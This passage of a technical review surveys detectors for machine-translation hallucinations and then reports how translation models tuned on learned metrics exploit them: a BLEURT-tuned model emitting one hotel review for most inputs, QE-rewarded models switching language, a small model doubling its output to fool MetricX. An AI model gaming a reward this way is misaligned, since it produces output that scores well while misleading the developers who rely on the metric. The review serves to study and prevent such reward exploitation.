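The repeated n-gram rule looks for oscillatory output. It counts the most frequent run of n words in the translation, does the same for the source, and flags the translation if

count in the translation − count in the source ≥ t

Raunak and colleagues used n = 4 and t = 2. Subtracting the source's count protects translations of texts that are themselves repetitive. But the rule can miss some repetition. "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" contains "is the name of" twice, and its German source repeats no run of four words. The difference is 1, which is less than t, so the rule does not flag the translation.

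The repeated-output rule flags a translation that the system has also produced for a different source sentence, so it needs a large collection of outputs to search. In their original form, both rules apply only to the 1% of outputs with the lowest quality scores, because two similar sentences can correctly have the same translation.

### Signals from inside the model

In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder distributes attention over the source tokens each time it writes a token. Let aₜⱼ be the weight that output token t puts on source token j, so that the weights for each t add up to 1. For a source of m tokens and an output of n tokens, two simple scores are:

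attention to the end token = (1/n) · Σ aₜ,end, summing over t

share of ignored source words = (number of source tokens j with Σₜ aₜⱼ < 0.2) / m

Both scores rely on the fact that the end token only marks where the source stops. A decoder that attends mostly to this token, and hardly to the source words, may be generating text without using the source.

The sequence log-probability, the average log-probability per token, is a by-product of translating, and a low value is suspicious. Disagreement among dropout samples measures confidence differently. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, usually only during training. Leaving it on and translating the same source N times gives alternatives h₁ … h_N, and the score is their average similarity to the original output y:

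(1/N) · Σ similarity(hᵢ, y)

A translation y is suspicious if the alternative translations look nothing like it. This check usually generates ten extra translations per sentence (N = 10) and compares them with y using METEOR, a word-matching measure.

### Learned metrics and token classifiers

A learned metric can be used as a detector by flagging outputs that score below a set threshold. COMET needs a reference translation to compute its score, while COMET-QE, an older QE model from the same family as CometKiwi, needs only the source and the output.

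A token classifier checks each word of the translation separately. Developers usually create its training data by replacing words in good translations and recording which words they replaced. The classifier learns to detect the replacements, and a sentence's score is the share of its tokens that the classifier flags.

### The German–English test of 2022

Guerreiro and colleagues compared ten of these detectors without deliberately inducing hallucinations. They trained a small German-to-English model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs. After removing badly matched pairs from the remaining third, they had about 1.3 million pairs to translate. They took each detector's 250 most suspicious outputs and sampled 250 more from its most suspicious 0.4%. Professional translators then labelled the resulting 3,415 outputs.

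Of these translations, all flagged by a detector, 2,048 (60%) were correct, 1,073 had less severe errors and 294 were hallucinations. Among the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 were strongly detached and 86 were oscillatory.

The repeated n-gram rule caught 32 of the 86 oscillatory outputs and raised no false alarms. The repeated-output rule caught only 10 hallucinations and flagged 37 other outputs, 18 of them correct. This is surprising because Vasileva and Sim, who reused the data, found the same sentence about a hotel's friendly and helpful staff 104 times. The quality filter is probably the reason, since the rule never applied to that sentence if the filter gave it a decent score. Quality filtering also reduced detection elsewhere. When Guerreiro and colleagues kept only the log-probability flags that COMET-QE also rated poorly, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations.

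Sequence log-probability was the best reference-free method, and it matched COMET, which needs a reference. The two attention scores target the same pattern but performed very differently. Nearly all the outputs with high attention to the end token were correct translations. The other score, the share of ignored source words, ranked second to log-probability among the reference-free methods and was the best of all methods at finding omissions. But log-probability also flagged most of the hallucinations this score found, so the score adds little to hallucination detection. Disagreement among dropout samples also worked fairly well, and much better on hallucinations than on milder errors.

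COMET-QE missed nearly all the fully detached outputs. Most of the outputs it flagged were wrong, but few were hallucinations. It did well only on oscillatory output, where it matched COMET. The usual explanation is that its training data of human-rated translations includes few examples of fluent text unrelated to the source. This weakness is worrying because developers might use the score as a reward.

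Most of the translations the token classifier flagged were correct, though it was the best detector of mistranslated names. Its training data contained small substitutions, which resemble a wrong name much more than an invented sentence about a hotel. An older rule from work on noisy data counts any output with a chrF below 1% as a hallucination. It flagged only two of the 1.3 million translations.

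Guerreiro and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on clean text of the kind the model was trained for. A sample of 10,000 translations gave almost the same thresholds as the full set. They also suggest flagging any output with a suspicious score on either log-probability or COMET-QE, because COMET-QE is better at detecting oscillatory output and log-probability is better at detecting the other types.

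The data limit these results in two ways. Every labelled output came from the suspicious end of some detector's ranking, so any hallucination that all ten detectors ranked as safe is missing from the data. The true recall of the n-gram rule, for example, may be lower than 32 in 86. The 118 fully detached outputs also include only 44 different sentences, so a detector's result for this type depends heavily on how it scores a few of those sentences.

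### Replacing the flagged outputs

Detection is more useful if the system can then produce a better translation. Regenerating 200 flagged outputs raised the share of correct ones from 33% to 85%, as described in the section on fault types. Almost all the outputs that were already correct stayed correct. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair, which Guerreiro and colleagues attribute to how closely these outputs resemble sentences in the training data.

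COMET-QE chose the replacements, although it had just failed as a detector. Detection requires ranking outputs for different sources against each other and identifying the very worst. A reranker compares ten translations of the same sentence, several of which are usually decent, and COMET-QE's training prepared it well for this.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tried other ways of choosing among candidate translations. They took 200 sentences, of which 55% had hallucinations as their original translations, and had three annotators judge the replacements. The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 54% with COMET-QE and to 56% with LaBSE, a measure of sentence similarity. LaBSE left fewer hallucinations, 16% compared with 22% for COMET-QE. Dropout with beam search produced better candidates than several decoding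 methods designed for variety. Automatic scores were still improving at ten candidates.

### Source contribution and sentence similarity

The same study tested new detectors on the German–English data. One of them, ALTI+, measures how much each output token depends on the source. It treats the network's internal representation of the token as a sum of vectors, one for each source token and each earlier output token, and calculates what share of the sum each vector contributes. If cₜⱼ is the share of source token j when the model writes output token t, then

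source contribution = (1/n) · Σₜ Σⱼ cₜⱼ

A low value means the model was mostly continuing its own text. ALTI+ requires full access to the model but doesn't require a second model or extra data.

The other detectors compare the source and the translation from outside. LASER and LaBSE are multilingual encoders that turn a sentence into a vector, ideally giving sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in any language. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

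similarity(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (|e(x)| |e(y)|)

An entailment model estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. Dale and colleagues multiplied the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. Their results, with precision measured at the threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations, were:

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
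|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.83 | 14% | 0.94 | 31% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.85 | 13% | 0.99 | 67% |
| COMET-QE | 0.70 | 14% | 0.66 | 6% |
| LASER | 0.79 | 14% | 0.91 | 21% |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 26% | 0.99 | 70% |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.91 | 24% | 0.99 | 60% |
| COMET (needs a reference) | 0.83 | 19% | 0.88 | 13% |

This study counted 323 hallucinations, 9.5% of the data, so flagging every output would give a precision of 9.5%. Log-probability does only slightly better, with a precision of 14% when set to catch 90% of all hallucinations. LaBSE nearly doubles that precision but still raises about three false alarms for every hallucination it catches.

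ALTI+ more than doubled the precision of log-probability on fully detached output but did not improve precision on hallucinations overall. This is probably because averaging over the whole output can give a half-detached sentence a fairly normal score. Under both methods, strongly detached outputs formed two groups, one scoring like fully detached output and the other like ordinary errors.

The encoders LaBSE and LASER do much the same thing, but they perform very differently. LaBSE was trained to pick the true translation of a sentence out of a set of wrong ones, which is close to the task of detecting a hallucination, whereas LASER was trained only to pull the vectors of matching sentences together. LaBSE was also the only detector that clearly ranked fully detached output as worst, strongly detached output next and everything else above both. The entailment model mostly gives scores close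 to 0 or 1, and it flags many omissions because the full source does not follow from a shortened translation.

### Optimal transport on attention

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) returns to attention, but measures how unusual the whole distribution is instead of looking for any one pattern. The method averages the attention each source token receives, πⱼ = (1/n) · Σₜ aₜⱼ, and measures how much of this attention would have to move to turn π into a typical distribution. This is an optimal transport distance, and the paper uses it in two ways.

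The first compares π with perfectly even attention:

distance to uniform = ½ · Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/m|

With four source tokens and attention of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the distance is 0.6, close to the maximum of 0.75. Perfectly even attention gives 0.

The second compares π with the attention behind good translations. The researchers stored the attention distributions of the 250,000 held-out translations with the highest COMET scores. For each new output, the procedure is:

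1. Draw up to 1,000 stored distributions from translations whose length is within 10% of the new one.
2. Compute the distance to each, this time also counting how far along the sentence the attention would have to move.
3. Average the four smallest distances.

A combined detector uses the first score where it is extreme, above the 99.9th percentile for good translations, and the second score otherwise.

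On the German–English data, the combined detector reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for log-probability and 0.92 for LaBSE. When set to catch 90% of the hallucinations, it wrongly flagged 48% of the other outputs, compared with 59% for log-probability and 27% for LaBSE. Most of the improvement over log-probability came from oscillatory output, where the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The length comparison probably helped, since repetition makes a translation unusually long for its attention pattern.

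The combined detector missed mild repetition such as "unmistakable in design and design". It also missed exact copies of the source, some of which the translators had labelled as fully detached. A model that copies attends to each source word in turn, much as it does when it translates, so its attention looks normal. Comparing the output with the source catches these copies and takes very little computation.

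In the same study, the newer QE model CometKiwi outperformed COMET-QE on identical data, with an AUC of 0.87 versus 0.70. CometKiwi's training data includes very poor translations and some hallucinations, which supports the explanation for COMET-QE's failure. To catch 90% of fully detached outputs, though, CometKiwi wrongly flagged 34% of other outputs, while LaBSE wrongly flagged only 0.5%.

### Introspection: attention to the same words throughout

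*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compares what happens inside a model when it translates normally and when it hallucinates. The researchers altered English sentences with misspellings, capital letters or an inserted word until an English-to-Chinese model hallucinated, which gave them 2,200 pairs of normal and hallucinated outputs. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each source token and earlier output token a share of the responsibility, with the shares adding up to 1.

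The source's total share of the attribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations. This contradicts the ALTI+ detector's premise that hallucinations draw less on the source. The two studies used different attribution methods, and one used provoked hallucinations while the other used natural ones. Either difference could explain the conflict. A low source contribution evidently helps detect hallucinations in some data, but it is not a defining feature of them.

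A better sign was that the contributions hardly changed from one output token to the next. A model that translates normally moves through the source, while a hallucinating model keeps drawing on the same few words, often at the beginning. To measure this, Xu and colleagues divide the output into blocks of k tokens, average the source contributions within each block to get vectors r₁, r₂ and so on, and compute

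staticity = average of cosine(rᵢ, rᵢ₊₁) over neighbouring blocks

The cosine is 0 if one block draws only on the first source word and the next only on the second, and 1 if both draw only on the same word.

They trained a tiny classifier, with fewer than 400 parameters, on staticity and on the contributions of the first and last source tokens. Its training examples were provoked hallucinations, but the test used natural ones: 111 among 408 English-to-Chinese translations of TED talks, and 189 among 423 German-to-English translations of European Union law. The AUCs were:

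| Detector | English to Chinese, talks | German to English, law |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection classifier | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| The same features computed from attention | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Model's own probability | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| COMET-QE | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| LASER | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Classifier fine-tuned on synthetic hallucinations | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Removing staticity lowered the introspection classifier's AUC by 15 to 17 points. Its false alarms were most likely on garbled translations that still followed the source, and it could miss hallucinations caused by a long stretch of rare words. The last row shows that a trained classifier can be brittle, since it did well on talks but no better than guessing on legal text, which was further from the news-like data it had learned from.

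Xu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on 10,000 English news sentences, without enrichment. Of the 20 outputs that the introspection classifier rated most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations. They then set each detector to flag only 1% of outputs and accepted a flag only if two detectors agreed. Introspection and LASER together flagged nine outputs, with 89% precision. Requiring different kinds of detector to agree is a good way to cut false alarms, but the test didn't measure how many hallucinations this missed.

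### Confidence as a detector: conflicting results

Log-probability was the best reference-free detector in a study of a 2022 German–English system, but worse than guessing in a study by Xu and colleagues. One likely reason is that the studies used different kinds of text. The German–English system translated sentences from the same collection as its training data, so low confidence was unusual and informative. Xu and colleagues used text from other fields. When they examined the detector's errors, they found low probabilities for faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities for hallucinations made of common words.

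Detectors that rely on the model's confidence can also miss repetitive hallucinations. In the optimal transport study, Guerreiro and colleagues also examined 7,000 translations from Nepali and 7,000 from Romanian, counting an output as a hallucination if at least two of three raters gave it 1 out of 100. Almost all of the 237 Romanian hallucinations were fully detached, and log-probability had an AUC of 0.92. Almost all of the 30 Nepali hallucinations were oscillatory, meaning they repeated words or phrases, and its AUC fell to 0.26. The model was more confident in its repetitions than in its other translations, perhaps because a phrase becomes easier to predict once it has already appeared. The share of ignored source words also failed on Nepali, with an AUC of 0.29, while LaBSE reached 0.92 and the combined transport detector 0.90.

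In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues tested detectors on 18 translation directions, using Meta's multilingual NLLB model. *OTTAWA* (2024), which describes a detector based on word alignment, counts 2,865 labelled examples in *HalOmi*, with between 145 and 197 in each direction. Dale and colleagues scored the detectors with a version of AUC that also checks whether full hallucinations rank as worse than partial ones. Log-probability was the most stable of the earlier methods across languages. The optimal transport detector performed close to chance, which they see as a sign that attention is an unreliable guide to what a model used.

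However, the set-up may have favoured log-probability. It prevented the translation model from repeating any run of four tokens, which rules out most severe oscillation. Log-probability is weakest on that fault, and the transport detector has its largest advantage there. This can't fully explain the transport detector's sharp drop in performance, because that detector also did well on fully detached output in German and Romanian.

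### Languages with little data

Detection is least accurate for low-resource languages, where it is most needed. In *HalOmi*, the best score for detecting hallucinations was 0.89 in high-resource directions and 0.79 in low-resource ones, which involved Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Most external models were much less accurate in the low-resource directions because they had been trained on little text in those languages. The entailment model, one of the two best detectors for German, did little better than chance. The exception was BLASER-QE, which adds a similarity predictor to an encoder trained on very many languages. It matched the best methods in high-resource directions and outperformed them in low-resource ones.

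The best method for detecting omissions in *HalOmi* was a variant of ALTI+ that works in the other direction. It averages how much the model used each source token, so source words the model never used lower the score. Omissions were generally harder to detect than hallucinations. The annotators discarded garbled outputs and outputs in the wrong language, so the results don't show how well the methods detect off-target output.

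Researchers often use the same encoders to count hallucinations in low-resource languages. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) used sentence similarity to compare ways of training small models on a larger model's translations. Training on several translations of each source produced fewer hallucinations by this measure in most language pairs, but not for English to Bambara, where the larger model was particularly poor. These counts depend on how well the encoder represents each language, so they are more suitable for comparisons within a language than between languages.

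*Fact over Fiction*, the 2026 study of Sinhala-to-English translation, trained a token classifier for that language pair alone. The researchers lacked natural examples, so they corrupted correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, inserting antonyms and sampling loose rewrites. The classifier takes the Sinhala source and the English output together as input and flags the sentence if it flags any token. On held-out examples of the same kind, its AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for both log-probability and LaBSE.

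A classifier trained this way could score well just by recognizing corrupted English. *Fact over Fiction* tested for this by pairing each translation with the wrong source. The AUC fell to 0.54, and the classifier flagged every faithful translation, compared with 4.5% when the source was right, which shows that it does use the source. But a version trained without the source still reached an AUC of 0.85, so the corruptions left obvious traces in the English. The comparison with log-probability is also somewhat unfair, because the study didn't divide total log-probability by length, so long sentences looked doubtful because of their length.

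The researchers then ran the classifier on eight real systems' translations of the same 1,485 sentences. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. No person checked these flags, and the classifier is known to flag harmless synonyms, so the counts are not error rates. The correlation between flags and model confidence was weakest in the strongest systems, at about −0.1. If many of the flags are right, good systems are confident in most of the faulty translations they still produce.

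### Translation by large language models

Language models produce a different mix of faults, including refusals, comments on the task and short, plausible additions. Vasileva and Sim built two detectors for this mix. One is a QE model fine-tuned on synthetic over-generations. The other uses a word aligner, which links each word of a translation to its counterpart in the source, and flags any run of two or more words with no counterpart. They chose alignment as a substitute for attention, which someone checking only the finished text cannot see.

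| Test set | QE model: precision / recall | Word alignment: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model output into Chinese, Russian and Japanese, mostly refusals and comments | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Problem cases from in-house development | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Short additions, English to Italian | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |
| German–English hallucinations from 2022 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.61 |

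Refusals and comments were easy to detect, but short additions were harder. The aligner found 17 of the 22 short additions but also raised 59 false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from normal differences between languages, such as an Italian phrase of several words for the English "get". Only three were helpful clarifications that a good human translator might add. The five additions the aligner missed were each one word long. Lowering the length limit to one word would catch them but raise even more false alarms. LaBSE was inadequate for short additions because an extra phrase on the same topic barely changes the meaning of the whole sentence.

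The bottom row of the table suggests that a detector trained on one kind of error may not work well on another. A QE model trained to recognise over-generation by language models caught only a quarter of the classic hallucinations. Its perfect precision there means little, since that test set contained only hallucinations.

Language models can also detect faulty translations. Vasileva and Sim report that Benkirane and colleagues found in 2024 that prompted language models beat BLASER-QE on *HalOmi*'s high-resource languages and roughly matched it on the others. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, gave several open models a source sentence with two translations and asked which was faulty. They used 100 examples in each direction between English and German and between English and French. Most of the faults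 were small, such as a changed date, number or pronoun. The best language models beat an entailment model that needs little compute in every direction except French to English.

On a related task with English paraphrases, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B scored between 0.69 and 0.94 depending on how the prompt was worded, and the entailment model scored 0.90. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The format is a more important limitation, because choosing the worse of two translations is easier than judging one translation alone, as a detector has to do in practice.

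### Detectors by type of fault

The table below covers systems not tuned on a reward. Decimals are AUCs on the German–English data, and counts refer to the 294 labelled hallucinations in that data. Dashes mark combinations without a separate result. Off-target output has no column because these studies did not measure it separately.

| Detector | Needs | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | Other faults |
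|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-gram rule | source and output | 0 of 118 | 0 of 90 | 32 of 86 | – |
| Repeated-output rule | many outputs | 7 of 118 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 86 | – |
| Attention to the end token | attention | poor | poor | poor | flags mostly correct output |
| Share of ignored source words | attention | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 | good on omissions |
| Sequence log-probability | token probabilities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 (0.26 on mostly oscillatory Nepali data) | weak on unfamiliar kinds of text |
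| Dropout disagreement | ten extra translations | fairly good on hallucinations overall | – | – | weaker on milder errors |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | full model access | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 | a variant is best on omissions |
| Optimal transport, combined | attention, stored good examples | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | misses exact copies; near chance in *HalOmi* |
| Introspection classifier | full model access | 0.91–0.97 on detached output in other data | – | – | false alarms on garbled but faithful text |
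| COMET | reference | 0.88 | below log-probability | best in the 2022 test | – |
| COMET-QE | second model | misses nearly all | poor | as good as COMET | good on milder errors |
| CometKiwi | second model | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | – |
| LaBSE | second model | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | flags some omissions, misses short additions |
| Entailment in both directions | second model | 0.99 | – | – | flags omissions; near chance in low-resource languages |
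| Token classifier (2022 test) | synthetic training data | poor | poor | poor | best on wrong names |
| Word alignment | aligner | 61% of the three types together | – | – | finds short additions, with many false alarms |

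## What happens when translation systems are tuned to please a learned metric

Hallucinations are so rare in an ordinary translation system that the main difficulty is finding them. When developers tune the system on a learned metric, a rare fault can become its usual output. Researchers have documented this for several kinds of reward since 2023. Most of the faulty outputs are familiar types: sentences detached from the source, repetition, text in the wrong language, and added content.

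The three tests of reward exploitation apply to each case: whether the output earns a high reward, whether an independent judge rates it worse, and whether it becomes more common under stronger optimisation. The researchers did not design their experiments around these tests, so some of the evidence is indirect.

### One hotel review for every source sentence

Yan and colleagues tuned translation models in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They used minimum risk training with 12 candidate translations per source and a single metric as the reward, and kept the model version that scored highest on that metric. Besides BLEU, BLEURT and COMET, they tried BERTScore, which compares the words of the output and the reference through vectors from a pre-trained model, and BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model gives to a text. The table shows how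 the scores changed for English to German. COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.

| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

Tuning the model on BLEURT lowered its BLEU score from 28.4 to zero. Of its 3,003 test outputs, 1,075 were the same German hotel review, in two versions that differ by one capital letter. The review praises the hotel's location and obliging staff, and it contains the nonexistent German word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). BLEURT ignores the source and scores this review highly against almost any reference, giving it 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was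 an unrelated sentence about sunshine. A text that a scorer rates highly whatever the input or reference is called a universal output.

The other outputs were repetitive too. Yan and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the output frequencies. The human translations reached 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 outputs, which means they were all different. The tuned model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as about 96 equally frequent sentences.

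Yan and colleagues give two causes, the first of which is skewed training data. The English–German collection contains many hotel reviews that say nearly the same thing, so the translation model could already produce such sentences easily. An earlier section described a German–English system that hallucinated a sentence about friendly hotel staff 104 times without being tuned on any reward. The second cause is that BLEURT gave such sentences high scores, so tuning on it could amplify this tendency. Yan and colleagues conjecture that BLEURT's own training data had a related skew.

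The other cause is the way some metrics work. After a German-to-English model was tuned on BARTScore, its two most frequent outputs were both "Mallorca!" repeated many times, and together they accounted for 278 test outputs. Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so a metric based on predicted probability scores it highly. For the same reason, log-probability was useless for detecting repetitive Nepali output. A variant of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is given the output had a different flaw, and tuning on it produced a suffix that the model could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

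Skewed data can't fully explain the collapse under BLEURT. Training from German to English used the same sentence pairs, but tuning on BLEURT caused no collapse there. The reward peaked after 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for English to German. English to Chinese also collapsed, while all three directions into English stayed stable. BLEURT may be more robust when it scores English.

The hotel review clearly passes the second test, since no reader would accept it as a translation and scores from COMET, which uses a different pre-trained model, collapsed. For the first test, the average BLEURT score rose 15% above the untuned model's, so the review usually outscored an ordinary machine translation, though perhaps not a perfect one. The evidence for the third test is that the other metrics fell further as training continued. No case in the literature is a clearer example of an output that is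 both a hallucination and the product of reward exploitation.

Two changes prevented the collapse. One was to mix in ordinary likelihood training on human translations:

loss = λ · (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) · (likelihood loss)

This worked best with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. The other method combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, which brought the entropy back to 11.55 bits. A hotel review that scores well on BLEURT scores poorly on the other metric. Yan and colleagues point out that the combination does not protect against a flaw that both metrics share.

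### Wrong languages and wrong lengths

Unlike BLEURT, quality estimation (QE) doesn't need a reference translation for every training sentence. He et al. tested QE as a reward in 12 settings, combining three QE models, two translation models and two groups of languages, one with plenty of data and one with little. The translation models were Llama-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-1.3B, an encoder-decoder. The researchers trained each model on four translation directions at once, using best-of-8 fine-tuning.

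Tuning raised average BLEURT on the test set in eight of the 12 settings and lowered it in the other four, by 0.2, 7.5, 18.0 and 19.2 points. All four used NLLB, and the three large drops were in the low-resource group. The final scores understate the problem because He and colleagues picked the best version of each model using development data. The training curves for one QE model, COMET-QE-DA, show that BLEURT fell while the reward rose in three of four settings, sometimes after improving at first.

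The table breaks down the drop of 18.0 points. Each pair of numbers gives the score before and after tuning.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | BLEURT with the penalty described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 55.1 |
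| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 65.9 |

Average COMET rose by 2.4 points, mostly because of Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET gained 16.5 points while BLEURT lost 13.3. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found severe off-target errors. COMET is closely related to the QE reward and apparently has the same weakness. ChrF fell to about 10 in the three damaged directions. English to Ukrainian improved on every measure in the same run, so a developer who checked only that direction would have missed the damage.

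Outputs in the wrong language or of abnormal length stayed rare until late in training, then surged. The worked example in the first section would predict this rapid growth from a low starting rate for best-of-k fine-tuning. These faults pass all three tests, as the whisky outputs in that example show.

He and colleagues' remedy was a rule that changes the reward:

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P, if the language is wrong or the length ratio |y|/|x| lies outside [L, U]

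r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y), otherwise

With P set to infinity, the method never kept a flagged candidate. An off-the-shelf detector checked the language. For each language pair, the interval [L, U] covers the most common half of the length ratios in the fine-tuning data, so it also excludes many ordinary translations. The method can tolerate these exclusions because it has eight candidates to choose from.

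In the worst-affected settings, the penalty turned the loss into a gain of more than six BLEURT points. Professional translators also compared a Llama-2 model's output before and after tuning with the penalty. They judged the tuned model's output better or equally good for 92.5% of sentences translated from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English.

The rule catches only length and language errors, so it misses a hallucination of normal length in the right language. Language detectors are also unreliable for languages with very little data. One result suggests that tuning can exploit such gaps. When NLLB was tuned on high-resource languages with the QE model UniTE as the reward, BLEURT fell by 0.7 points with the penalty and 0.2 without it. He et al. speculate that the model was exploiting errors unrelated to length or language. They also tried minimum risk training with a penalty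 but could not get it to train stably.

### Patching a QE reward three times

Liu and colleagues ran into the same problems with newer models in 2026 and fixed the reward one flaw at a time. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations, so they trained only on untranslated news text in 22 languages. They used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, with the reference-free version of MetricX as the reward. They measured quality with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses the same tokenizer for every language.

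| Reward | Wrong-language outputs | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 |
| QE only | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 |
| QE and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 |
| QE, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – |

When trained on the QE score alone, the model almost stopped writing in the requested language. Like CometKiwi, MetricX is not told which language was requested, so it does not penalize output in another one. It may even have rewarded the switch, because Liu and colleagues deliberately trained on directions in which the model was weak, and a good translation into a language it knew well would often preserve the meaning better than a poor one into the requested language. The KL penalty did not prevent this. Some of the fall in length probably comes from the change of language, because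 a tokenizer usually needs fewer tokens for a major language than for a minor one.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exploited MetricX by writing its translation twice, which the larger models never did. By the end of training, it repeated every translation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to MetricX's design. A single network handles both reference-based scoring and QE, and its training inputs join the source, the output and, where available, a reference into one text. A repeated translation therefore resembles an output followed by a perfectly matching reference. In the printed example, the words "Chinese translation:" separate the two copies, and the Chinese text mistranslates USA Gymnastics as a general sports association.

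MetricX gave similar scores to very different faults in translations of their example sentence, which is about making gymnastics safe for athletes. On its scale from −25 to 0, a Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry scored −2.05, and an English paraphrase of the source scored −3.08. The Korean answer and the doubled Chinese text, whose scores are in the first section, fell in between.

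The first patch used a language detector to give any output in the wrong language a reward of −25, the worst possible score. This fixed the language, but the outputs were now too long, averaging 79 tokens compared with 62 for human references. The model's spBLEU was lower than before any tuning. xCOMET, a learned metric, did not reveal the problem. Even with wrong-language outputs set to the minimum score, this model scored 71.9, slightly higher than the fully patched model's 71.3.

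To discourage additions and omissions, Liu and colleagues added a word alignment score. An embedding model pairs each source word with an output word of similar meaning. If the source has m words, the output has n, and there are a pairs, then

precision = a/n, recall = a/m

alignment score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Invented words lower the precision and omitted content lowers the recall. The reward was the QE score plus 20 times the alignment score.

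This patch created a new loophole, because the best possible match for a source word is the word itself. Suppose a source and a good translation each have ten words, and eight of the translation's words find a partner. Its alignment score is 0.8. An output that leaves half the source words untranslated might pair all ten and score 1.0. After the scores are multiplied by 20, the mixed-language output is 4 points ahead. By comparison, the four faulty outputs in the gymnastics example lie within about 1 point of each other on MetricX. The reward therefore favors copied words, and training on it can lead to text that switches between languages. The language detector often missed the switching because it assigns a single language to the whole text.

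The third patch closed that gap with MaskLID, a tool that finds passages in a second language. The reward masks those passages before it computes the alignment score, so copied words no longer raise it. The final model outputs the wrong language slightly more often than the version with only a language check, but its translations are close to the references in length and have the highest spBLEU. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human annotators preferred the final model for 42% of sentences and the untuned model for 24%. From English to Kannada, they preferred the final model for 51% and the untuned model for 10%.

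The weight of 20 came from a search. Raising it from 0 to 20 lifted spBLEU on the validation data from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX and xCOMET got slightly worse. At 25, spBLEU dropped to 16.7 and the learned metrics worsened further. Perhaps the alignment score has its own flaws, which the model learns to exploit once the score is weighted heavily enough.

The wrong-language outputs easily pass the second and third tests. On the first, GRPO favours only outputs that score above their group's average, so wrong-language answers must often have outscored right-language ones. But many of those right-language answers were probably poor, so this isn't quite a comparison with a correct translation. The doubled translations also pass the second and third tests, and scoring a correct translation on its own and then repeated would show whether they pass the first. The case for mixed-language output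 is weaker because it rests on preliminary experiments.

### A second reward that takes over

A reward with several parts can fail even if one part measures translation quality reasonably well. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tuned small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese or Chinese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT and a readability score.

With Llama-3.2-3B, readability in Japanese rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Easy words raise the readability score, and the model began by avoiding difficult Japanese words but ended up not writing in Japanese at all. For a sentence about technology and working from home, it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation from a model tuned by a different method scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total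 of 1.09. The English sentence's lower BLEURT score was far outweighed by its higher readability score. In the Chinese experiment, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

Ichihara and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO combines rewards. It adds them up first and standardises the total, so the reward that varies most dominates the advantage. If the K rewards are uncorrelated and reward i has standard deviation σᵢ, its correlation with the advantage is

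σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)

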